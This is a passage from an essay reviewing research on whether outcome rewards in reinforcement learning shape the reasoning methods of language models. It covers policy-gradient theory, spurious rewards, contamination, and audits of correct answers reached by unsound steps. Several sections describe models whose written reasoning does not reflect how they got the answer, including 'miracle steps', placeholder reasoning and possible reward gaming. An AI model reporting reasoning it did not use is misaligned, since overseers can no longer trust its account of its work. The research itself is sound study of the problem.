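Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied this kind of spread in a setting simple enough for proofs. The state of the world is a list of D numbers. At each time step the world changes the state by a fixed matrix A, and a controller adds a correction, which is the state multiplied by a matrix K that training adjusts. A second matrix, B, determines how the correction affects the state, so that

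next state = (A + BK) × current state.

The loss of a run is the sum of the squared distances of the state from zero. Training starts with K at zero, which means no correction, and lowers the loss of runs from a limited set of starting states. The loss is lowest exactly when the controller brings every trained starting state to zero in one step. If the trained states leave some direction uncovered, infinitely many controllers meet this condition, and they can do anything in the uncovered direction.

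Suppose the state has two dimensions, corrections act on it directly, and every training run starts at (1, 0), on the first axis. A controller then has four numbers. Minimizing the training cost fixes the two that govern its response to states on the first axis and leaves the other two free.

In one example, a state stays where it is unless the controller moves it. During training, the state starts on the first axis, and every correction the controller learns acts along that axis, so the state never leaves it. The controller learns to cancel a displacement on the first axis but learns nothing about the other axis. If the state then starts at (0, 1), the controller does nothing, and the state stays there and adds 1 to the cost at every step.

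Suppose instead that the world swaps the axes at every step, so an uncorrected state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back again. The controller does nothing at first, so the first run visits both axes and the first update improves the response on both. With ten steps per run and the step size that Razin and colleagues used, this single update makes the controller bring the starting state used in training exactly to zero. Training then stops, because the cost can go no lower. The same update also removes 5/6 of the displacement when a run starts on the second axis. The remaining sixth adds (1/6)² = 1/36 to the cost of a run from (0, 1), whereas a controller that had learned only about the first axis would add 1.

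Minimizing the training cost leaves the same two numbers undetermined in both worlds. The results differ because of the states the controller visited before training reached that minimum. In the swapping world, a fully trained controller started at (1, 0) never reaches the second axis, so its competence there comes entirely from earlier runs, when it still performed poorly.

Razin and colleagues proved general versions of these results. The trained controller applies no correction to any state at right angles to every state seen in training. In a world that cycles through all D axes, with runs of H steps, however, its error in unseen directions is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² times that of a controller that minimises the training cost but does nothing in those directions. This fraction equals 1/36 in the two-dimensional example and approaches zero as runs get longer.

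They also proved that in worlds with a randomly drawn matrix A, a single update reduces the expected error in unseen directions. The guarantee is extremely weak, at most about 1.5 parts in a hundred billion with five dimensions and five steps. But over 20 experimental runs at that size, controllers learned a substantial amount about unseen directions in the random and cycling worlds, and nothing in the world where states stay put. The theory doesn't explain why controllers often learned less in the random worlds than in the cycling one.

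The pattern also appeared in neural networks that controlled a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadcopter. An untrained controller lets both fall, so training included states lower than the starting states. The trained networks performed almost perfectly when started from lower states. To check that the training objective had not forced this result, Razin and colleagues trained other networks to do well from the original starting states and badly from the lower ones.

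Rules about inductive bias learned from supervised learning, such as a general preference for simple solutions, may not predict such choices in reinforcement learning. When a linear regression has many perfect solutions, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. In the control problem, the controller with the smallest weights ignores unseen directions, but training in the cycling world produces a different controller.

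These theorems fit premise 3 well, since infinitely many controllers are equally good and the course of training determines which one is found. A designer who understands the system can still influence which one by choosing starting states that lead training through the situations that matter. The cost function in these experiments also counts every time step, so it gives more information than a reward for the final result, but it still left the controller's behaviour open.

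### When outcome rewards find the direct route

Two members of that team later proved a more favourable result about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) gave a small transformer two separate chains of linked points and a starting point on one of them. They rewarded it only if it ended at the last point of that chain. The model can follow the links forward one by one, but it can also move back and forth along the same chain for any number of steps before reaching the end and get almost the same reward.

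Training provably settles on the direct route if a fixed share of the training problems start within a few links of the end. The model can then follow chains from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than it saw in training. If every problem instead starts at least a certain fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even after training time exponential in that length. From far away, a model that still makes many random moves reaches either end about equally often, so the reward gives almost no information about which moves were good.

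The proof assumes that the starting model is more likely to step forward than backward. This gives the direct method an initial advantage, so the result is compatible with the softmax example, where the more common method wins. The proof doesn't show that training on outcome rewards would find the direct route if the model started out more likely to step backward.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on systems of arithmetic equations, using outcome rewards. Training only on the hardest problems, level 15, gave 52.9% accuracy on new level-15 problems. Training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture that stopped at level 10 still gave 91.6%. On a simpler version of the task, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the dependencies back from the question and then computing the values in order.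 Outcome training can thus lead to a method that most designers would endorse, at least when the training problems include easy ones.

### Does sound reasoning win because it works?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue more broadly against the pessimistic reading of premise 3. They prove, without relying on a special task, that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning whenever correct chains of thought lead to right answers more often than incorrect ones do.

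Let α be the probability that a correct chain of thought ends in the right answer, β the same probability for an incorrect chain, and p the share of chains that are correct. Wen and colleagues count a chain as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. If GRPO samples large groups, the average advantage approaches

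(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct chains and −p(α − β)/σ for incorrect chains,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When α is greater than β, the advantage is positive for correct chains and negative for incorrect ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily makes correct reasoning more common, although nobody checks the reasoning.

Suppose that correct chains succeed 90% of the time and incorrect ones 30%, and that 20% of chains are correct. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the standard deviation is √(0.42 × 0.58) ≈ 0.494. The average advantage is then (0.9 − 0.42)/0.494 ≈ +0.97 for a correct chain and (0.3 − 0.42)/0.494 ≈ −0.24 for an incorrect one. The signal in favour of correct reasoning is strong even though most chains are incorrect.

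The condition is plausible for much of mathematics, where sound reasoning is usually the most reliable way to get the right answer. An outcome reward is the same for any two chains of reasoning that reach the right answer, but over many attempts it favours the kind that gets there more often. Defenders of process supervision therefore can't assume that it is neutral between sound and unsound reasoning.

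To test the idea, Wen and colleagues compared the model Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on outcome rewards. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. By this measure, the original model catches up with the trained one as K increases and sometimes overtakes it, which had led other researchers to suspect that such training adds little. Wen and colleagues instead counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. The trained model then kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions at every K up to 1,024.

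The results on other tests were less clear. On two easier sets of problems, Math-500 and AMC23, the original model could already find correct solutions within a few attempts, so there was less room for improvement. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model did no better. The measurements also depend on the language model, with 8 billion parameters, that judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it check each chain several times, combined its verdicts in three different ways and inspected some of the hardest cases by hand, but they acknowledge that it makes mistakes. The AIME results still support the claim that outcome training can improve visible reasoning.

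### What the average conceals

The theorem compares the average correct chain with the average incorrect chain. An individual unsound method can do much better than the average incorrect chain. In the example above, the incorrect chains might consist of a shortcut that succeeds 60% of the time and a variety of worse attempts:

| Reasoning | Share of chains | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
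| Correct | 20% | 90% | +0.97 |
| Unsound shortcut | 20% | 60% | +0.36 |
| Other incorrect reasoning | 60% | 20% | −0.45 |

Incorrect chains still succeed 30% of the time on average, and the theorem's condition still holds. But training also reinforces the shortcut, because its 60% success rate is above the overall average of 42%. The shortcut's share starts to fall only when the overall average rises above 60%. In this case, under natural policy gradient, the share would rise from 20% to about 24% before falling.

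Ordinary softmax training can make correct reasoning less common, even when every correct method succeeds more often than the shortcut. Suppose the correct chains are spread over 20 methods and the other incorrect chains over 60, with each method having a probability of 1%. The gradient on each correct method's score is 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.42) = 0.0048, and the gradient on the shortcut's score is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.42) = 0.036. After the softmax function turns the new scores into probabilities, the total share of correct reasoning is slightly lower. The advantages have the signs that Wen and colleagues proved, but their conclusion that correct reasoning becomes steadily more common does not follow in this case.

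The result of Mei and colleagues implies that, with exact gradients, correct reasoning would still win out eventually. But a real run might end before that happens, or the rare correct methods might stop appearing in the samples. The theorem is therefore most reassuring when the starting model already uses a sound method fairly often.

Rad and colleagues found a similar condition by studying faulty answer checkers. They define J as the probability that the checker rewards a good output minus the probability that it rewards a bad one. In their model, bad outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and nothing changes systematically if it is zero. When they added artificial errors to the rewards of a programming task, the direction of change also reversed at zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if designers want valid reasoning, a right answer reached by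 faulty steps is a false positive. If a good output is defined as one with valid reasoning, J is α − β, which is 0.6 in the example.

However, the model of Rad and colleagues assumes that all bad methods have the same chance of earning a reward, so it excludes the unusually successful shortcut. Real errors can be distributed much less evenly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs pass, and estimated that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Its training experiment still found no amplification of such programs, consistent with the model's prediction for a positive J. Those programs gave wrong results that a better test could catch, unlike an unsound method that reaches the right answer.

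If sound and unsound reasoning succeed equally often, both advantages are zero and the outcome reward favours neither. This is true for the pupil who strikes out digits, because striking out and dividing both succeed every time on the four training fractions. If unsound reasoning succeeds more often, the theorem's conclusion is reversed and training favours unsound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail when a model has picked up biases that happen to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

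They also repeated the outcome training from the same 32-billion-parameter model and tracked its reasoning throughout. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of its responses. The remaining flaws may be hard to remove partly because, when every answer in a group is right, each reward equals the group average, so the formula gives sound solutions no advantage over flawed ones.

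## Experiments that fix the reward and change the starting point

The most direct test of premise 3 is to train different starting models with the same outcome reward, problems and algorithm, then compare the methods that result. If the methods differ, the reward alone did not determine them. These experiments can show how much the starting point matters for real language models, which theorems about simplified systems cannot.

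When two trained models use different methods, their final scores help explain why. If the scores are equal, the reward did not favour either method, and something about the starting models determined which one each learned. If one model scores higher, the reward favoured its method, but training from the other starting point did not reach it.

### Which format wins

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, so they knew which worked solutions each model had seen. Some solutions came from TinyGSM, a collection of short Python programs, and others from OpenMathInstruct1, which also uses code but in a recognisably different format. The researchers then rewarded the models only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The models consistently converged on a single format.

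In one comparison, two models with 150 million parameters trained on the same TinyGSM data, but one made four passes through OpenMathInstruct1 and the other made eight. Before outcome training, the first model wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and the second had a similar mix. Under the same reward, the first shifted to the TinyGSM format and the second to the OpenMathInstruct1 format. The second model ended up less accurate than the first, although its TinyGSM solutions had initially been more accurate than its OpenMathInstruct1 solutions.

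The softmax calculation suggests that a method's starting frequency and success rate determine whether it wins. Here the starting frequencies were similar and TinyGSM was the more accurate format in the second model too, so those two factors don't obviously explain why the models diverged. Model size also made a difference. On a mixture that included solutions in ordinary language, a 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM code, while a one-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language.

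In most runs, however, the winning format had been the most accurate at the start, as Wen and colleagues' more optimistic theorem would suggest. Designers might also be happy with any of these formats, so the experiment supports premise 3 but does not show that the winning method was one they would reject.

### Whether the model uses its reasoning

Process supervision has little influence over a method that the written steps don't reflect. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) separately measured whether outcome training makes models rely on their written reasoning and whether a reader could follow that reasoning to the answer.

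Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how far the answer depends on the text before it. Suppose a model writes T tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and then an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record p_k, the probability that it gives the same answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning, and average over all the cuts:

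CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With H_b the entropy function from Fan and colleagues' bound,

JS(p, q) = H_b((p + q)/2) − (H_b(p) + H_b(q))/2.

Suppose the probability of the final answer is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half. The divergence is 0.531 bits at each cut in the first half and zero after that, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first tenth of the text, CIR is only 0.05, even though the answer depended on that tenth. A low score can therefore mean either that the model ignored its reasoning or that it reached the answer early and kept writing.

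Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a verifier, a second model (GPT-4o mini), can recover the answer from the reasoning. The researchers first delete the answer wherever it appears in the text. The verifier then follows the reasoning to an answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient, since reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

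Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises. Outcome training generally improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a task that required transforming a grid of numbers, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model trained on a logic puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

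Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores. The rank correlation between initial and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. We would expect this if premise 3 were true, but it is weak evidence, because some tasks may need written reasoning more than others both before and after training.

A comparison with models trained to answer directly suggests that the need for written reasoning varies between tasks. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained without written reasoning were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Where either measure ended high, models trained with reasoning had an advantage of 18 points. The text was not helping on the low-scoring tasks, so the low scores don't just reflect models that reached the answer early and kept writing.

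### A few worked examples

To change the starting point deliberately, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They obtained worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in 2, 8, 64 or 512 of them, without training it on the final answers. They then applied the same outcome training as before. The approximate final values were:

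| Example traces before outcome training | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

During outcome training, both measures fell without examples and rose with them, although the reward was the same. Even two or eight examples made a large difference, while outcome training used 20,000 problems on each task. This is strong evidence that the starting point affects whether a model comes to rely on its visible steps.

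This experiment is not a clean example of a tie, however, because accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without examples but reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with larger numbers of them. The outcome reward therefore favoured the models that reasoned more explicitly, but ordinary training failed to find their method. A designer could fix this reachability problem with a few examples, without a judge of steps.

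In a second experiment, where accuracy was closer to equal, Yu and colleagues returned to the original starting model and added either CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Each addition generally improved both measures, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The policies therefore scored about equally on answers but differed in how much they used and explained their reasoning, and the outcome reward did not favor the more transparent ones. A model could have gamed the SR reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed such repetitions.

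Outcome training alone sometimes makes reasoning more transparent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the ReasoningGym tasks, CIR and SR both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A plausible explanation is that the model had to reason in writing to make gains that large.

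Model size may matter too. Most tasks ended with low scores in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, whereas SR generally improved in a 7-billion-parameter version. These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and many of the tasks are narrow puzzles, so the share of tasks with falling scores probably doesn't apply to those systems.

### Behaviour too rare to reward

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used an artificial task to test whether models can reach a rewarded behavior from different starting points. They trained some copies of the models to produce a particular film quotation more often and others to avoid it almost completely. They then gave all the copies the same reward for producing it. Only the copies that already produced the quotation learned to do so reliably, while the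 others never received the reward.

A starting probability above zero was not always enough for a model to learn the behaviour. An unmodified model that produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 updates before learning it, and a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Clay and colleagues found that models can learn behaviour they almost never show at first if the reward also gives credit for partial progress. In their mathematics task, a judge gave that credit for valid intermediate steps. As in the combination-lock example, step rewards may help a model reach a method, which supports premise 4 in one respect.

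### Rewards unrelated to the answer

If the starting model has a strong influence on the method, training might bring out an existing habit even when the reward carries no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Its initial accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 49.4%. They trained copies of it with different rewards:

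| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were ones the model itself had often given. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse.

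Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python and predicts the output itself because it can't run the code. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its solutions. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.) Random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

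Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, wrote code in 92.2% of its solutions, but its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% without it. Rewarding wrong answers made code more common in the mathematics model and less common in the general one, so each model moved towards the method that worked better for it.

To check that code was contributing to the gains, Shao and colleagues made models begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without further training, this raised the mathematics model's accuracy by 15 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. This comparison is less controlled than Zhao and colleagues' because the models differ in architecture and training data as well as habits.

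Shao and colleagues suggest that a random reward strengthens behaviours that are already common because GRPO clips its updates. Averaged over many samples, GRPO's advantage under a random reward is zero for every output, but clipping limits how far updates can move a token's probability from its previous value, typically to within 20%. If the probability leaves this range by chance, clipping blocks updates that would move it further out but not those that would bring it back. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never exceed, so clipping can only push it up.

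### Memory or ability?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that much of the gain came from test problems in the model's training data. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of them word for word. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a set of problems newer than the Qwen model, neither model completed any this way. The researchers also generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Accurate rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's performance on these, while random rewards gave no reliable gain.

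The evidence of contamination is strong, but contamination may not explain all the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found such gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, but not in a smaller Qwen mathematics model that may also have seen the test problems. They also disputed the role of clipping, because it affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs and performance often improved without it. They attributed the gains to the strength of the starting model, since random rewards do less damage when most sampled answers are already correct.

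Explanations based on a model's sampled answers are incomplete too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected data. They saved each version's answers to newly generated arithmetic problems and assigned rewards at random. They then trained both versions on the same answers and rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

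| Source of the answers | Version trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. But the gains are erratic. In a wider test of 12 versions from the later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. Mao and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than method, so their result is better evidence about reachability than about which method a model adopts.

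*Checking the Checkers* still calls the cause of these gains an open question. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warned that large gains on Qwen models do not necessarily reflect real improvements in capability. This uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone using the scores to measure progress, but less for premise 3. Random rewards may bring out memorised answers, a habit of writing code or some more general ability, but in each case the model had acquired it before the rewards began.

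### Two ways to add on a clock

The experiments above compare written solutions, scores or the effect of text on an answer, but they don't identify the calculation inside the network. Researchers have identified it in much smaller networks trained on a single task.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 8 + 6 = 2. One method, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm, treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

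The other method, the Pizza algorithm, averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 on the clock. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 0 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and one copy can work for pairs of numbers where another fails.

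Both kinds of network can learn the task almost perfectly from the same data. Which algorithm a network learns depends on its width, its random starting weights and how strongly it uses attention (the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different inputs). A small change in width or attention strength can be enough to switch the algorithm. This was supervised learning, in which each training example supplies the correct sum, so the differences reflect inductive bias rather than a failure to sample one of the methods.

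More recent work disputes that the two algorithms are fundamentally different. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)*, both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Groups of neurons respond to numbers at different regular spacings, and the network combines the groups to find the answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations (2025)* argues that the Pizza networks' internal representation is a flattened torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that a network of another design learns in full. It also argues that networks trained on modular addition tend to turn such representations into answers in the same way.

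Whether these networks use one method or two therefore depends on how finely we describe the computation. Changes in architecture and starting weights affect the details, but perhaps not the overall algorithm. A designer who wanted correct sums would have little reason to object to either version.

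## Audits of correct answers for unsound methods

The two ways of adding on a clock differ, but premise 2 requires methods that designers would reject. Researchers look for such methods by auditing correct answers. They collect outputs that earned, or would have earned, the full outcome reward, and have people or other models check the work behind each one. If the checkers find unsound methods, then the trained system uses some methods that are unsound but earn the same reward as sound ones.

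An audit describes a finished system, so by itself it doesn't show whether training made unsound methods more or less common. Wen and colleagues found that outcome training raised the share of right answers that had correct reasoning, but a large share could still have unsound reasoning at the end of training.

### Six ways to be right by an unsound method

The most detailed audit is *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, by Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 9,000 mathematics problems with outcome rewards alone. They then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 competition problems.

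Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, drafted a list of the ways in which faulty reasoning had led to correct answers. Four doctoral students with training in advanced mathematics checked the solutions, classified the faulty ones and could propose kinds that were missing from the list. They discarded five problems, one because it needed a diagram and four because they could not judge the solutions confidently. The final list has six kinds:

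| Kind | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and declares a general rule, which happens to be true | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct result suddenly, after confused or invalid work | 21 |
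| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets the sign of x wrong when the question asks for its absolute value | 15 |

Their example of a numerical coincidence is striking out the 6s in 16/64.

A similar coincidence occurred in a solution to a longer problem. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model undid the three operations in the right order but counted each one as a whole round. It therefore went back two rounds instead of six, but still got the correct answer, (−7, −1), because any two consecutive rounds cancel out. If the question had asked for the position after five rounds, the same method would have given (7, −1) instead of (7,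 3).

Mang and colleagues compared the annotators' verdicts with an automatic judge's. The annotators had rejected as unsound the solutions behind 152 of this model's 403 correct answers, or 38%. This amply supports premise 2 as stated.

However, a solution can contain a flaw without using a method that a designer would reject. Many competent people divide by x without checking that it isn't zero when they only need the answer, and testing a few cases is a normal way to find a rule, though it doesn't prove one. The audit by Mang and colleagues also counts minor flaws. In one of their examples, a different model solved the moving-point problem by proving that two rounds cancel out, which settles the answer, but then made an arithmetic mistake while double-checking.

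Numerical coincidences and miracle steps are the clearest cases of methods to reject, and they make up 43 of the 131 classified solutions. If the same proportion held among the 152 rejected answers, about 12% of the model's correct answers would be of these two kinds. This rough estimate is probably more relevant to the argument than 38%.

### Jumping to a known answer

Miracle steps are puzzling because the written work doesn't show where the model got the correct result. In one case, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the right pair with no derivation, checked it only for n = 1, and stated that it was the only solution.

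Mang and colleagues suspected that the model could often produce the answer without any reasoning. They tested this by making it write only a final answer and using beam search, a method of finding a model's most probable outputs, to list its top 64 candidates. The list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with the other kinds of flaw.

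Luck does not explain figures this high. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues also doubt that the problems were easy, since the model solved competition problems like these in fewer than 20% of single attempts, even with written reasoning. They think answers memorised in pretraining likely contributed. Wu and colleagues found that an earlier Qwen model could complete many benchmark problems word for word, which makes this more plausible.

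If they are right, the model can jump to an answer it already has when its derivation is failing. But they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. The annotators found just 21 solutions with miracle steps, so the difference between 83% and 63% may reflect only about four solutions. Also, the comparison group consisted of other flawed solutions. If the correct answer were on the list just as often for problems the model solved soundly, access to the answer could not by itself explain why the model sometimes skips the derivation.

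### Stronger models on selected problems

To see whether larger models had the same fault, Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 each wrote one solution per problem. People who checked the solutions found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 (14%), 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 (42%) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48%).

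These rates are a poor guide to how often the models reason unsoundly in general, because the selection removed every problem the small model had ever solved soundly and kept those where a right answer is easier to reach than to justify. In one geometry problem, for example, all the models overlooked the possible orders of four points on a line. The annotators also noted that o4-mini wrote very terse solutions, so some of its apparent gaps may be steps it worked out but didn't write down. The result does show that more capable models still had the problem in 2025.

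### Rewarding the reasoning instead

Mang and colleagues then trained a second copy of the same starting model on the same problems, but rewarded it for the quality of its solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, designed to allow full marks for any valid method. Another small model learned to predict the score Gemini would give a solution under the rubric, and this predicted score replaced the outcome reward. The score is for the whole solution, so it is not strictly a step reward, but it does depend on the visible steps.

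They compared the two models by Verified Pass@N, which, like Wen and colleagues' stricter version of Pass@K, counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also sound. Gemini judged the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME with 1,024 attempts, the outcome-trained model scored 26.7% and the rubric-trained model 62.6%. Their plain rates were higher by 31.2 and 21.3 points respectively, which puts them at about 58% and 84%. The rubric-trained model also had the higher plain rate at every number of attempts. So outcome training had missed a policy that does better even when judged only by outcomes, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment with worked examples.

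Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged the results, so it might have favoured the rubric-trained model. The annotators' verdicts suggest that it didn't, although it was too strict with both models. It passed only 9 of the 304 correct answers that the annotators rejected, but it flagged 93 of the 555 that they accepted. About a quarter of its flags were therefore wrong by the human standard, and the verified rates are probably somewhat too low.

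The improvement looks smaller by the same verdicts than by the AIME figures. People rejected 153 of 457 correct answers from the rubric-trained model, or 33%, compared with 38% for the outcome-trained one. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, while the number of unsound ones stayed almost the same. This may be partly because the rubric-trained model answered more of the hard problems, where flaws are more likely.

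The kinds of flaw changed more clearly. In a larger sample that Gemini classified, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed. This count excluded solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, so it cannot include flaws that the rubric missed entirely. Such flaws do occur, since 17.6% of solutions with the reward model's top score were unsound.

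The experiment supports premise 4, since a reward that depended on the reasoning produced more sound solutions. It does not show how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from a stronger model's help. Mang and colleagues say that separating the two would require having Gemini score solutions without rubrics, which they could not afford.

### Logic, audio and medicine

Logic allows a cleaner audit than mathematics because a program can certify the right derivation. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave language models sets of rules and asked what follows from them. One type of question asks whether a statement holds in every stable model, which is a self-consistent set of conclusions. If the rules have no stable models, the answer is yes, because there is no exception. A solver that doesn't notice the lack of stable models can still reach yes by applying the rules one after another.

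Nearly all correct answers from the frontier models stated the decisive fact that no stable model existed. Only 1 of 23 correct answers from a Qwen model did so, and none of 25 from Llama 3. Qwen and Llama 3 had used a shortcut that gave the same answer as the right method only on the first type of question. When the question was whether the statement holds in at least one stable model, the shortcut gave the wrong answer and their accuracy dropped sharply.

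*SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about audio recordings from Southeast Asia, reports a similar difference between models. The recording contradicted or did not support the stated reasoning for 8.7% of correct answers from Gemini 3.6 Flash, 15.0% from GPT-Audio 1.5 and 26.1% from the smaller MERaLiON-3-10B. Another language model assigned these labels, and an author checked only a small sample of them.

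An unsound method is harder to define in medicine. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) describes a rare neurological case that most of the human analysts got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right condition, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis. A doctor might well want that diagnosis but still refuse to act on it.

Automatic judges accept too much of such reasoning, according to *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), because fluent text built from true facts about a patient can lead to a recommendation that the facts don't support. Two judges may also disagree. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, two language models labelled the explanations behind GPT-5.2's correct answers to Spanish medical examinations. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.65 on the type of reasoning and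 only 0.42 on whether the explanation was faithful.

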